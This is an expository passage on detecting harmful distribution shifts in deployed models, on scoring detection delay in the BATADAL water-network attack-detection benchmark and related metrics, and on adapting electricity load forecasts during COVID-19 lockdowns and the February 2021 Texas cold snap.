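The bound is also a poor estimate of the delay at these settings. In the same simulation, the rule described next had a delay of only about 1,300 predictions, compared with the 2,012 given by log A / h, because the first-order formula omits terms that are still large.

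### Using input changes to trigger labelling

A harmful shift often changes the inputs too, and the monitor can observe inputs without labels. Cao's trigger compares the average inputs in the latest block of cases with the average inputs in the Californian data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the monitor labels every case in the next block. Cao set the threshold so that Californian data would trigger labelling for a share b of blocks.

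A case without a label multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1, so wealth can grow only through labelled mistakes. The input change therefore does not count as evidence of harm, and the false-alarm guarantee stays the same however large the shift is.

Cao tested the trigger on the Californian income and commuting models, with error limits of 20.1% and 34.4% and A = 1,000,000. Each of 500 runs began with 5,000 Californians and then switched to another state for up to 200,000 people. The table shows the mean delay for one harmful shift on each task. Runs without an alarm count as a delay of 200,000.

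| Shift and label budget | Input trigger | Fastest label-only rule | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, South Dakota, 1% | 1,156 | 3,972 | 82,920 |
| Income, South Dakota, 0.2% | 1,293 | 16,255 | 195,950 |
| Commuting, Nebraska, 1% | 838 | 3,715 | 77,356 |
| Commuting, Nebraska, 0.2% | 858 | 16,682 | 193,592 |

When everyone was labelled, detection took 878 people in South Dakota and 803 in Nebraska, so the input trigger's delay was close to the best possible, especially for commuting. Across three harmful shifts per task and three budgets, the fastest label-only rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the trigger. The comparison favours the label-only rules, because Cao gave them the exact Californian error rate and picked the fastest of three after seeing the results. At the 0.2% budget, random labelling raised no alarm in about nine runs out of ten.

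The inputs from these states differ greatly from California's, though, which is the easiest case for the trigger. Cao did not test weak or delayed input changes.

### When the trigger fails

The trigger can request far too many labels when the inputs change without making the model less accurate. After the switch to Washington DC, where the income model is more accurate than in California, the monitor requested more than 99% of labels. At the 0.2% budget, an operator would have expected to pay for about 400 labels over 200,000 people but would have had to pay for about 199,600. The same happened with the commuting model in Alaska. The monitor raised no false alarm there, but an operator with a fixed number of reviewers would not have had enough of them to provide the labels.

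Cao also tried resetting the reference inputs once the labels showed that the error was below the limit. In DC, this cut the share of labels requested to about 2% over the whole period, and to between 0.15% and 0.7% in the second half. Cao tested the reset only on the income task.

The trigger can also miss a rise in error. Cao kept the California inputs unchanged and switched some of the model's results from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which raised the commuting error from 30.9% to 39.4%. The input trigger missed the change in all 500 runs at the 0.2% budget and in 411 of them at the 1% budget.

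A hybrid rule gives half the budget to the input trigger and half to a label-only rule. At the 0.2% budget, it missed 49 of the 500 changes, while a label-only rule with the full budget missed two. The hybrid's mean delay was about 70,000 people, compared with 42,500 for the label-only rule and 2,700 with every label. When the inputs did shift, the hybrid was almost as fast as the trigger alone, so an operator who can't rule out a concept shift with unchanged inputs should include the label-only rule.

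Small increases in error are still hard to detect. When the income error rose to 21%, just above the 20.1% limit, with unchanged inputs and a 0.5% budget, Cao's main label-only rule missed 472 of 500 changes within a million people. This was partly because the rule rounded down when computing its score, which made the score tend to fall at any error below 21.9%. A version that rounded to the nearest unit and had no cap on the score missed none, with a mean delay of about 103,500 people, but it was slower than the main rule to detect larger increases.

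Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) made the case for a fallback before these experiments, in *MLDEMON*. They showed that an existing method, which requests labels only when the model's confidence scores look unusual, has no useful worst-case guarantee, whatever anomaly detector it uses. Their own method labels more often when the inputs look unusual but never goes longer than a set interval without a label. On eight data streams, including spam filtering and the recognition of masked faces, it gave a better trade-off between the number of labels and the error in tracking the model's accuracy. They did not measure detection delay.

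### Estimating accuracy from confidence or predicted errors

Some operators have no labels after deployment. The simplest way for them to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence in its chosen answers. If the average is 87.5%, the estimated accuracy is 87.5%. A common refinement is to choose a confidence threshold so that, on old labelled data, the share of cases above it equals the known accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy.

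Both approaches can fail under covariate shift if the confidence is right only on average. The streaming service's model is correct for 95% of frequent listeners and 80% of occasional ones, so its accuracy is 92% when 80% of listeners are frequent. If it reports 92% confidence for everyone, its average confidence matches its accuracy at first, but stays at 92% when the mix moves to 50/50 and the accuracy falls to 87.5%. If it instead reports 95% for frequent listeners and 80% for occasional ones, its average confidence falls to 87.5% along with the accuracy. The confidence therefore has to be right for each kind of input, including kinds that were rare in the old data.

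In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's error from the inputs. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank most large errors above most small ones. Using old labelled data, they choose one cut-off for what counts as a large error and another for the predicted error above which a case is flagged. They set both so that at most a fifth of flagged cases have a small true error.

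Suppose 10% of old cases have large errors. The second model correctly flags 7.2% of all old cases and wrongly flags another 1.8%, for a total of 9%. If it later flags 15% of cases, the method subtracts the old 1.8% and estimates that at least 13.2% of cases now have large errors. After allowing for sampling error, it raises an alarm if this estimate exceeds the old 10% plus the tolerance. A more sensitive version compares the 13.2% with the 7.2% of old cases that the second model flagged correctly.

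The false-alarm guarantee depends on one assumption, that false flags never make up a larger share of all cases than they did in the old data. Amoukou and colleagues argue that a substantial violation would require a shift specifically toward the rare cases whose true error is small but whose predicted error is large. They report finding only small violations in realistic data.

However, an ordinary covariate shift can violate this assumption. If the flagged group grows from 9% to 15% of cases and a fifth of its members are still false flags, false flags rise from 1.8% to 3% of all cases, and the method overstates the share of large errors by 1.2 points. That is harmless when the true increase is large, but it could cause a false alarm when the true increase is close to the tolerance.

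Tests of the method used income models, each trained on one state's 2014 census data. After 3,300 people, the data switched to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The average alarm came at person 3,727, about 430 people after the change, but this apparently excludes the 52% of harmful shifts that the method missed. Averaging the predicted errors without the cut-offs detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

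Cao's study shows how such a miss happens. Its error forecasts for South Dakota, West Virginia and Montana were far too low. All three were below the 20.1% limit, so an operator who relied on them alone would have taken no action.

### Why no label-free method covers every shift

No improvement to the second model can remove this problem entirely. If every subscriber started to do the opposite of what the model predicts, while their listening habits stayed the same, its error rate would rise to 100%. The inputs, predictions, confidence scores and predicted errors would be the same as if nothing had changed, so a monitor without labels would have the same chance of raising an alarm. A monitor with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm would therefore have at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm when every prediction is wrong.

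A shift in the inputs doesn't show whether the error rate has passed its limit, because the same unlabelled data can occur with different error rates. Suppose the limit is 15%, the share of frequent listeners falls from 80% to 50%, and the error rate on them stays at 5%. If the error rate on occasional listeners is still 20%, the overall rate is 12.5% and an alarm would be false. If it has risen to 40%, the overall rate is 22.5% and an alarm would be correct.

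Amoukou and colleagues' assumption does not prevent such misses. If every prediction is wrong, no flagged case has a small error, so there are no false flags and the assumption holds. The guarantee against false alarms therefore still applies, but the monitor raises no alarm.

Defenders of label-free methods reply that the methods shouldn't be judged on arbitrary concept shift. Models tend to fail on particular groups, and if those groups stay difficult, the error rate is likely to rise as their share of the data grows. Amoukou and colleagues tested this by leaving parts of four tabular data sets out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, although the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors.

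Their reply is strongest where there is a physical reason for P(Y | X) to stay fixed. Fog on a camera lens makes an image harder to classify, but it doesn't change what stands in front of the camera. The reply is weaker for incomes, prices and customer behaviour, where the studies of shifts between states found that the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes. Unlabelled data can't reveal whether it has. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same point about medical models in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They call a fixed P(Y | X) typically unverifiable in practice without an explicit test, and such a test needs labels.

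### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Even a small number of labels removes the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model supply synthetic labels for the unlabelled cases and use true labels to correct its mistakes. At each time step the estimated risk is

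average synthetic loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled cases

Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they give 13% and the true labels give 15%, so the synthetic labels underestimate the error rate by 2 percentage points. Adding this difference to 12% gives an estimate of 14%. Because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same current data, the bias in the synthetic labels cancels on average, however poor the labels are. The monitor then applies the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to these estimates, with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee.

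Poor synthetic labels slow detection. Zhang and colleagues multiply both synthetic terms by a weight η, which they set from past data to minimize the variance. With one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction ρ² · 15/16, where ρ is the correlation between true and synthetic losses. The reduction is 23% at a correlation of 0.5 and 76% at 0.9.

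In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues with gradually increasing noise, the true average risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who allows a smaller chance should expect longer delays.

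They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the monitor that used only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at step 509 with synthetic labels from a three-billion-parameter model, and at step 450 with labels from the much stronger GPT-4.1. Compared with using only true labels, the GPT-4.1 labels cut the delay by about a third, from about 250 steps to 170.

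That saving is much smaller than the one from Cao's input trigger, but it does not depend on a detectable change in the inputs. It requires the true labels to come from a random sample of current cases. If an operator labels only the cases that customers complain about, the correction is biased, and more unlabelled data won't remove the bias.

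## Attacks on a water network: scoring how fast anomalies are detected

Delay in detecting an attack on a water network can have physical consequences, such as a tank overflowing because a pump that should be off keeps running. In 2017, seven teams competed to detect simulated attacks on such a network from its sensor readings, with half of their score based on speed. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition, known as BATADAL. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) calls it the most widely cited benchmark for detecting attacks on water distribution. Each attack has a known start, which serves as the change point for scoring. The detector is often a model trained on normal data, so covariate shift can affect it too.

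### The network, the data and the teams

The network, C-Town, represents a real, medium-sized water system with 429 pipes, seven storage tanks, 11 pumps and five valves. Nine small industrial computers monitor the tanks and control the equipment. A central system records 43 readings every hour, including tank levels, flows, pressures and whether each pump is on.

The organizers simulated three data sets. The first covers a year without attacks, and the second contains seven attacks, which the organizers only partly labelled. They scored the teams on the third, which covers 2,089 hours and contains seven more attacks. These attacks last between 30 and 100 hours each and total 407 hours. In four of them, the central system also received false readings, such as recordings from a day or two earlier. Each reading could then look normal on its own, so a detector had to find readings that were inconsistent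 with each other.

Mashor Housh and Ziv Ohar ran a hydraulic simulation of the network and compared its output with the reported readings. Brentan's team trained neural networks to forecast tank levels and watched for a jump in the forecast errors. Giacomoni's team used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in normal data, and flagged readings that didn't fit them. The other teams either combined several methods, such as checking the pumps' control rules and then using a neural network, or trained a classifier on the labelled attacks.

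### How the competition scored speed

The time to detection (TTD) is the time from the start of an attack to the first hour that the detector flags during it. If the detector misses the attack, TTD equals the attack's full duration. The speed score is

S_TTD = 1 − average of (TTD / duration of the attack)

A second score measures how well the detector classifies individual hours:

S_CLF = (share of attack hours flagged + share of safe hours not flagged) / 2

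The final score S is the average of the two.

Suppose two detectors each flag 50 hours of a 100-hour attack and no safe hours. Both have a classification score of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The first flags the opening 50 hours, so its speed score is 1 and its final score is 0.875. The second flags the closing 50 hours, so its speed score is 0.5 and its final score is 0.625.

The most common measure in this field, the point-wise F1 score, can't tell these two detectors apart. It combines precision, the share of flagged hours that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack hours flagged:

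F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Both detectors have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

A weakness of the competition's score is that it favors constant alarms over none. A detector whose alarm is always on gets 0.75, while one that never raises an alarm gets 0.25. Taormina and colleagues accept this bias because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

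### The results

The table names each team by its lead members. The F1 scores follow from the counts that Taormina and colleagues report.

| Team | Attacks detected | Speed score | Classification score | Final score | Safe hours flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housh and Ohar | 7 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Abokifa | 7 | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 69 | 0.88 |
| Giacomoni | 7 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 5 | 0.91 |
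| Brentan | 6 | 0.857 | 0.931 | 0.894 | 45 | 0.89 |
| Chandy | 7 | 0.835 | 0.768 | 0.802 | 541 | 0.54 |
| Pasha | 7 | 0.885 | 0.660 | 0.773 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Aghashahi | 3 | 0.429 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 195 | 0.42 |

Judging by their speed score, Housh and Ohar detected every attack almost immediately except the last, which took them about seven hours. But the organizers had given every team the computer model that generated the data, and water demand followed a regular pattern. Taormina and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on a real network, where demand varies more and nobody has an exact model.

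Chandy's team finished above Pasha's, although Pasha's detector was faster on average and flagged 14 safe hours, while Chandy's flagged 541. Pasha's team lost points because its alarm kept switching off, so it covered only a third of the attack hours. An operator who sends out an engineer at the first alarm would probably prefer Pasha's detector. F1 has a similar problem, because it puts Brentan's team, which missed one attack completely, slightly ahead of Abokifa's, which detected all seven.

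The difference between speed and coverage also matters for newer results. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had a language model write physical checks for C-Town, such as that a pump's flow must be zero when the pump is off. With Claude Opus 5.5 writing the checks, the detector had an F1 of 0.878 on the test attacks, compared with 0.504 for PCA, the best of six standard methods.

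Most of that gain came from keeping the alarm on for longer during attacks. In the four attacks with false readings, PCA flagged between 17% and 30% of the hours, and the new detector flagged between 82% and 99%. The reported precision, recall and final scores imply speed scores of roughly 0.93 for the new detector and 0.90 for PCA. The average delay therefore fell only from about 10% to about 7% of an attack's duration. The new detector's final score of 0.927 would have tied for third place in 2017, although it had neither example attacks nor the hydraulic model.

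### Point adjustment

Many studies of industrial detectors report an F1 score after point adjustment, a method introduced by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*. If the detector raises an alarm at least once during an event, the evaluator counts every time step of that event as detected. Point adjustment does not change alarms outside events.

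In this ten-step example, an event begins at step 3 and the detector raises its only alarm at step 10:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm after adjustment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before adjustment, recall is 1/8 and F1 is 0.22. After adjustment, both are 1, the same as for a detector that raised the alarm at step 3 and kept it on, so the scores no longer reflect the seven-step delay.

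Kim, Choi and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random alarms also score well under this rule. Suppose one event lasts 500 steps and makes up 5% of the data, and a detector flags 1% of all steps at random. The chance that at least one flag falls within the event is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. After adjustment, recall is about 99%, precision is 84% and F1 is 0.91. Without adjustment, F1 is 0.02. Longer events help the random detector even more, and events in the common benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 steps.

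Kim and colleagues compared published detectors on WADI, a data set from a scaled-down water distribution system, and none beat random scores after point adjustment. Without point adjustment, the detectors did little or no better than an untrained neural network. In *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026), a random detector reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.891 on synthetic labels.

Supporters of point adjustment reasonably argue that one alert during an event can be enough for an operator to act, so it makes little sense to penalize a detector for the remaining hours. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a software library for time series, argues that point-wise scores don't measure what operators care about because anomalies usually span periods of time. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, on the grounds that one industrial fault often affects many consecutive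 readings. Labels can also be imprecise. Kim and colleagues found that some stretches labeled anomalous in a water-treatment data set look much like normal operation.

This argument supports counting each event once, but it doesn't justify the inflated precision. In the random example, adjustment turns one chance flag into 500 correct ones, which outweigh the false alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score when one warning is enough. This score combines the share of events detected with the precision before adjustment, and would give the random detector about 0.10 instead of 0.91.

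Other fixes change the condition for adjustment. Kim and colleagues propose adjusting only if the detector flags more than K% of the event. With K set to 20, a single alarm at step 3 or step 10 would not qualify, so the rule excludes chance detections but also penalizes a useful early warning. Another variant gives credit only for an alarm within the first k steps of the event. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) reduces the credit gradually as the alarm gets later.

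### Measures that reward early alarms

The table shows how two detectors score on several measures in the ten-step example. One raises its only alarm at step 3 and the other at step 10.

| Measure | Alarm at step 3 | Alarm at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 steps | 7 steps |
| Point-wise F1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BATADAL speed score | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Numenta reward | 0.99 | 0 |
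| Range-based recall, weighted toward the start | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Affiliation: average distance to the alarm | 3.5 steps | 3.5 steps |

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (2015) rewards only the first alarm within a window around each event. The reward is 2/(1 + e^(5y)) − 1, where y runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end. In the table, the window is the event itself. False alarms and missed events reduce the total. The reward falls slowly at first, so an alarm halfway through the window still earns 0.85, while BATADAL's speed score would be 0.5.

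Range-based recall, which Nesime Tatbul and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds up the parts of an event that the detector covers, and the evaluator can give early steps more weight. In the table, the eight steps of the event have weights from 8 down to 1, so the first is worth 8/36 of the total and the last 1/36. With equal weights, both detectors would score 1/8. Range-based recall can therefore measure different things in different studies.

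Affiliation measures compare the distance in time between alarms and events with the distance that random alarms would give. They give credit for alarms slightly before or after an event, which helps when the labels are imprecise. But they don't reward early alarms more, because an alarm in the middle of an event is closer to the rest of it, on average, than an alarm at the start. They are also lenient. On 250 real series, Lyu found that a single run of a random detector had a median affiliation F1 of 0.68. The best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on at least a quarter of the series.

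*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) checked 37 measures against nine properties that a good measure should have, and none had all nine. Only the Numenta score and the average delay always score an earlier alarm better when everything else is equal. The average delay lacks a more basic property, that catching an event should score better than missing it, because one late catch can raise the average.

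Evaluators can match the detectors' false-alarm rates, as described for CUSUM, and report delays and missed events separately instead of using a combined score. An operator can then compare the delay, in hours, with the time available to act. But evaluators have to estimate the false-alarm rate from normal data, and it holds in operation only if the network's normal behavior stays the same.

### When normal operation changes

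The best-known data set from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant in Singapore, is an example of this problem. It has readings from 51 sensors and actuators, with seven days of normal operation for training and four days with attacks for testing. Normal operation differs between the two periods. *DAICS* (2020) points out that pump P102 has only one state in the training data but takes a second normal state in the test data. The distributions of some sensor readings change too. This is covariate shift, because the inputs have changed but their correct label is still "no attack".

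In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five detectors that compare actual readings with expected ones. They set each alarm threshold so that 1% of the normal training readings exceeded it, then applied it to the test period. They also tried a trailing threshold, continually recalculated from the preceding 12 hours.

| Detector | Normal readings flagged, training threshold | Attack readings flagged, training threshold | Normal readings flagged, trailing threshold | Attack readings flagged, trailing threshold |
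|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 79.6% | 93.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| FuSAGNet | 79.2% | 94.6% | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| TranAD | 78.3% | 93.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| NSIBF | 80.3% | 94.1% | 3.3% | 71.1% |
| GeCo | 1.3% | 68.8% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

With the training threshold, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings instead of the intended 1%. GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal data, flagged 1.3%, so the effect of the shift depends on the detector as well as the plant. Shi and colleagues did not identify the physical cause of the shift. They used the same measure of deviation for all five detectors, so these figures don't reflect the detectors' original alarm rules.

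A detector that flags 80% of normal readings will seem very fast, because its alarm is usually already on when an attack begins. NSIBF's classification score would be 0.57 under BATADAL's formula. If its speed score were close to 1, its final score would be about 0.78, higher than the scores of two of the seven teams.

The trailing threshold removed most of the false alarms, but for every detector except NSIBF it also removed most of the detections. One SWaT attack lasts about ten hours, long enough to fill most of a 12-hour window and contaminate it. Updating the whole description of normal behaviour, and pausing the updates whenever alarms became frequent, worked well for FuSAGNet, which then flagged 71.2% of attack readings and 1.4% of normal ones. The same procedure reduced the share of attack readings that GeCo flagged to 5.2%, so updating a description that still fits can make detection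 worse.

When Shi and colleagues trained GDN on BATADAL, the original reference still fitted the later data well enough that they could keep it. Demand in BATADAL is simulated and regular, which makes false alarms easier to control than they were at the SWaT plant.

### Delays in recent studies

Some recent studies of industrial control data do report detection delay. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares three detectors on one SWaT attack that lasts more than eight minutes. The new method detected it in 43.5 seconds, while two neural-network detectors, TranAD and USAD, took 88.0 and 112.5 seconds. The comparison gives no matched false-alarm rates, so it can't establish which detector is really faster.

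*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) tests a detector on four SWaT scenarios. The detector caught two in the first window of data and two in the second, for an average delay of half a window. The isolation forest, a standard method, caught only one scenario, in the first window. Leaving out its three misses would give it an average delay of zero and repeat the error in the drift-detector benchmark.

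*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) uses a detector that raises an alarm only after sustained evidence, which lengthens the delay but reduces false alarms. On HAI, a data set from an industrial control testbed, the detector caught 35% to 80% of attacks, depending on the recording, with few false alarms.

Part of a reported delay may also be unavoidable. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the effects of an attack may take several minutes to appear in the readings. If the labels start when the attack does, even a perfect detector would have a delay.

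### How much delay a tank allows

BATADAL divides each delay by the attack's duration, so one hour in a two-hour attack counts the same as five hours in a ten-hour attack. Taormina and colleagues acknowledge that some operators may prefer a score that accounts for the damage. For a filling tank, the limit follows from the volume of water:

time to overflow = tank area × (full level − current level) / (inflow − outflow)

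tolerable delay = time to overflow − time needed to respond

In one of BATADAL's training attacks, two pumps ran for 60 hours and tank T1, which is full at 6.5 metres, overflowed. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose the tank has an area of 800 square metres, the water is at 4 metres, and inflow exceeds outflow by 200 cubic metres an hour. The level then rises by 0.25 metres an hour, and the tank is full after ten hours. If operators need two hours to confirm an alarm and stop the pumps, the tolerable detection delay is eight hours.

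| Starting level | Rise per hour | Time to overflow | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 0.25 m | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.0 m | 0.50 m | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 6.0 m | 0.25 m | 2 hours | None |

An alarm after nine hours would come too late in all three cases, yet in a 60-hour attack it would earn a speed score of 0.85. The operator should calculate the deadline for the worst likely conditions, such as a nearly full tank at night, when people use little water. In the last row, even an instant alarm leaves no time to spare, so that tank needs an automatic shut-off that works without the monitor.

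A deadline also determines the smallest change the monitor can detect in time. With hourly readings and an average of one false alarm a year, the average run length is 8,760 readings. By the first-order CUSUM formula, an average delay of eight readings then requires a KL divergence of (log 8,760) / 8, or about 1.13 per reading. For a normally distributed score, that is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The BATADAL simulation calculated the network's state every 15 minutes but reported it only once an hour. If all four readings an hour were available and independent, a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations would be enough. These are average delays, so the operator should also check the share of events detected within eight hours.

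BATADAL's data are unreliable for judging the damage after an overflow. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) observes that after one attack meant to make tank T2 overflow, the system immediately returns to its regular cycle, although a real tank would need time to get rid of the excess water.

A leak has no comparable deadline, because every hour of delay loses more water. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) therefore compares leak detectors by the hours of leakage they miss and the cubic metres of water lost. A leak of five cubic metres an hour that goes unnoticed for ten days wastes 1,200 cubic metres.

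## Electricity demand forecasts in lockdowns and extreme weather

Grid operators can store little electricity compared with what customers use, so they have to match generation to demand at every moment. They use a forecast of demand, or load, to decide which power plants to start. If the forecast is too low, they may run short of power, and if it is too high, they pay for plants they don't need.

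Forecasting models are trained on data from past years. In the lockdowns of spring 2020, the weather and the calendar were ordinary but people used less electricity than usual, which is concept shift. In extreme cold or heat, temperatures are outside the range of most of the training data. This is covariate shift if people still respond to a given temperature as they would have before.

### Ordinary weather, lower demand

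In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how much the lockdown worsened forecasts of French national load. All three worked at EDF, the main French electricity provider, which forecasts load mostly with generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up separate effects, here those of temperature, the time of year, the day of the week, and the load one day and one week earlier. They fitted one GAM for each half-hour of the day, using data from 2012 to August 2019.

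The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.39% from September 2019 to March 15, 2020, and by 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. The team used measured temperatures instead of forecast ones, so bad weather forecasts can't explain the rise. The GAM had learned the usual changes in load between days of the week, such as the jump from Sunday to Monday. In lockdown, every day's load curve came to look like a Saturday's, and the model kept predicting too much load.

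A monitor that tracked only the weather and the calendar would have missed the fall in electricity demand during lockdowns. Recent loads are also inputs to the forecast and did reflect the fall, but detecting it there requires the same meter readings as computing the forecast error.

### The Kalman filter in five steps

The team's most accurate single method keeps the shape of each GAM effect but rescales it with a multiplier. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, updates the multipliers once a day.

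The update is easier to follow with a single multiplier θ, the load as a percentage of the old model's forecast. Let P be the variance of the error in θ, and σ² the variance of the daily noise. Each day:

1. Forecast the load as θ percent of the old model's forecast.
2. When the meter readings arrive, compute the error e, the actual percentage minus θ.
3. Compute the gain K = P / (P + σ²), the share of the error to carry into the next forecast.
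4. Replace θ with θ + K · e.
5. Replace P with (1 − K) · P + Q, where Q allows for further change by tomorrow.

Suppose σ² = 1, P = 0.1, and the load suddenly drops by 10%. The gain is 0.09, so the next forecast falls by only 0.9 points. If Q keeps P at 0.1, about half the error remains after a week. An operator who knows that a lockdown has begun can raise P to 10, which raises the gain to 0.91 and lowers the next forecast by 9.1 points. P then shrinks as readings come in, and the gain falls to 0.48 a day later. Keeping the gain permanently high would copy each day's noise into the next day's forecast.

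### How much of the loss adaptation recovered

Obst and colleagues tested the filter with and without such a jump in uncertainty at the start of the lockdown. These are the average percentage errors for some of their methods:

| Method | Before lockdown | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no jump | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
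| Kalman filter, jump on March 16 | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the fixed GAM's error was 3.44 points above normal. The filter without a jump removed 34% of that increase, and the filter with a jump removed 61%. From mid-April, the two removed 71% and 87%. The jump works like an alarm with no delay, so the gap between the two filters shows how much a prompt alarm can help even a model that already adapts every day.

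Even the better filter, the one with a jump, reduced the error only a little at first. Over the first two days, its root-mean-square error was 2,674 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed GAM and 1,984 MW for a GAM adjusted with data from Italy, where the lockdown had started a week earlier. The adjusted GAM later lost its advantage because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

The weighted mix included a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, that forecast was worse than the fixed GAM, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it was too low while the others were too high, and including it cut the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

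### Retraining on a few weeks of data

Retraining a demand forecasting model on recent data can increase its error. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested neural networks on 12 regions of Europe and the United States in the first half of May 2020. For the United Kingdom, a network trained on data from 2018 and 2019 had an error of 10.11%. Retraining it on the 11 weeks up to April 30 raised the error to 13.78%. The retrained network did worse than the old one in seven of the 12 regions. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, since the retrained network's errors were much larger in the second test week than in the first.

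Adding data on people's movements worked better. Apple and Google were publishing daily figures on how much people travelled, and using these as an input cut the British error to 8.74%. Training the networks for several regions together, with some shared layers, cut it to 4.46%. Both versions had lower errors than the old network in all 12 regions. Mobility was a variable missing from the old network, as the local wage level was from the income model.

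These gains are larger because they are measured against a weak baseline. For France, the old network's error was 22.71%, while the fixed GAM's was 3.12% over a period that includes the same two weeks. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports a smaller gain for US data, where using mobility data reduced the error by about 25% to 40%.

Operators with experienced staff also had trouble forecasting demand. Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts that California's grid operator published for a sample of April days. The operator overestimated load by 1.28% in 2019 and by 5.39% in 2020. By April 2020, people had been at home for a month and staff had already adjusted the forecasts.

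### Texas, February 2021

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as at least three days with minimum temperatures in the lowest 5% for the month, and puts the February 2021 storm in Texas about 8°C below that threshold. A model has to extrapolate at such temperatures.

Two US bodies responsible for grid reliability investigated the blackouts that followed. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) gives the error in successive forecasts of the February 15 peak, for the Texas operator ERCOT and for the southern region of its neighbour MISO:

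| Forecast made | ERCOT | MISO South |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | −8.95% | −17.87% |
| 4 days ahead | −4.60% | −15.16% |
| 3 days ahead | −4.12% | −12.54% |
| 2 days ahead | −0.36% | −5.68% |
| 1 day ahead | −0.05% | −1.17% |

ERCOT's day-ahead forecast was about 40 MW below an estimated peak of 76,819 MW. For two days from the morning of February 15, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, mostly because equipment froze or gas supplies failed. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died. The lost generation caused this disaster, which a perfect day-ahead forecast would not have prevented.

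The earlier errors still mattered because some plants need more than a day to start. On February 11, when MISO ordered those plants to prepare, its forecast for the southern region was about 4,700 MW too low.

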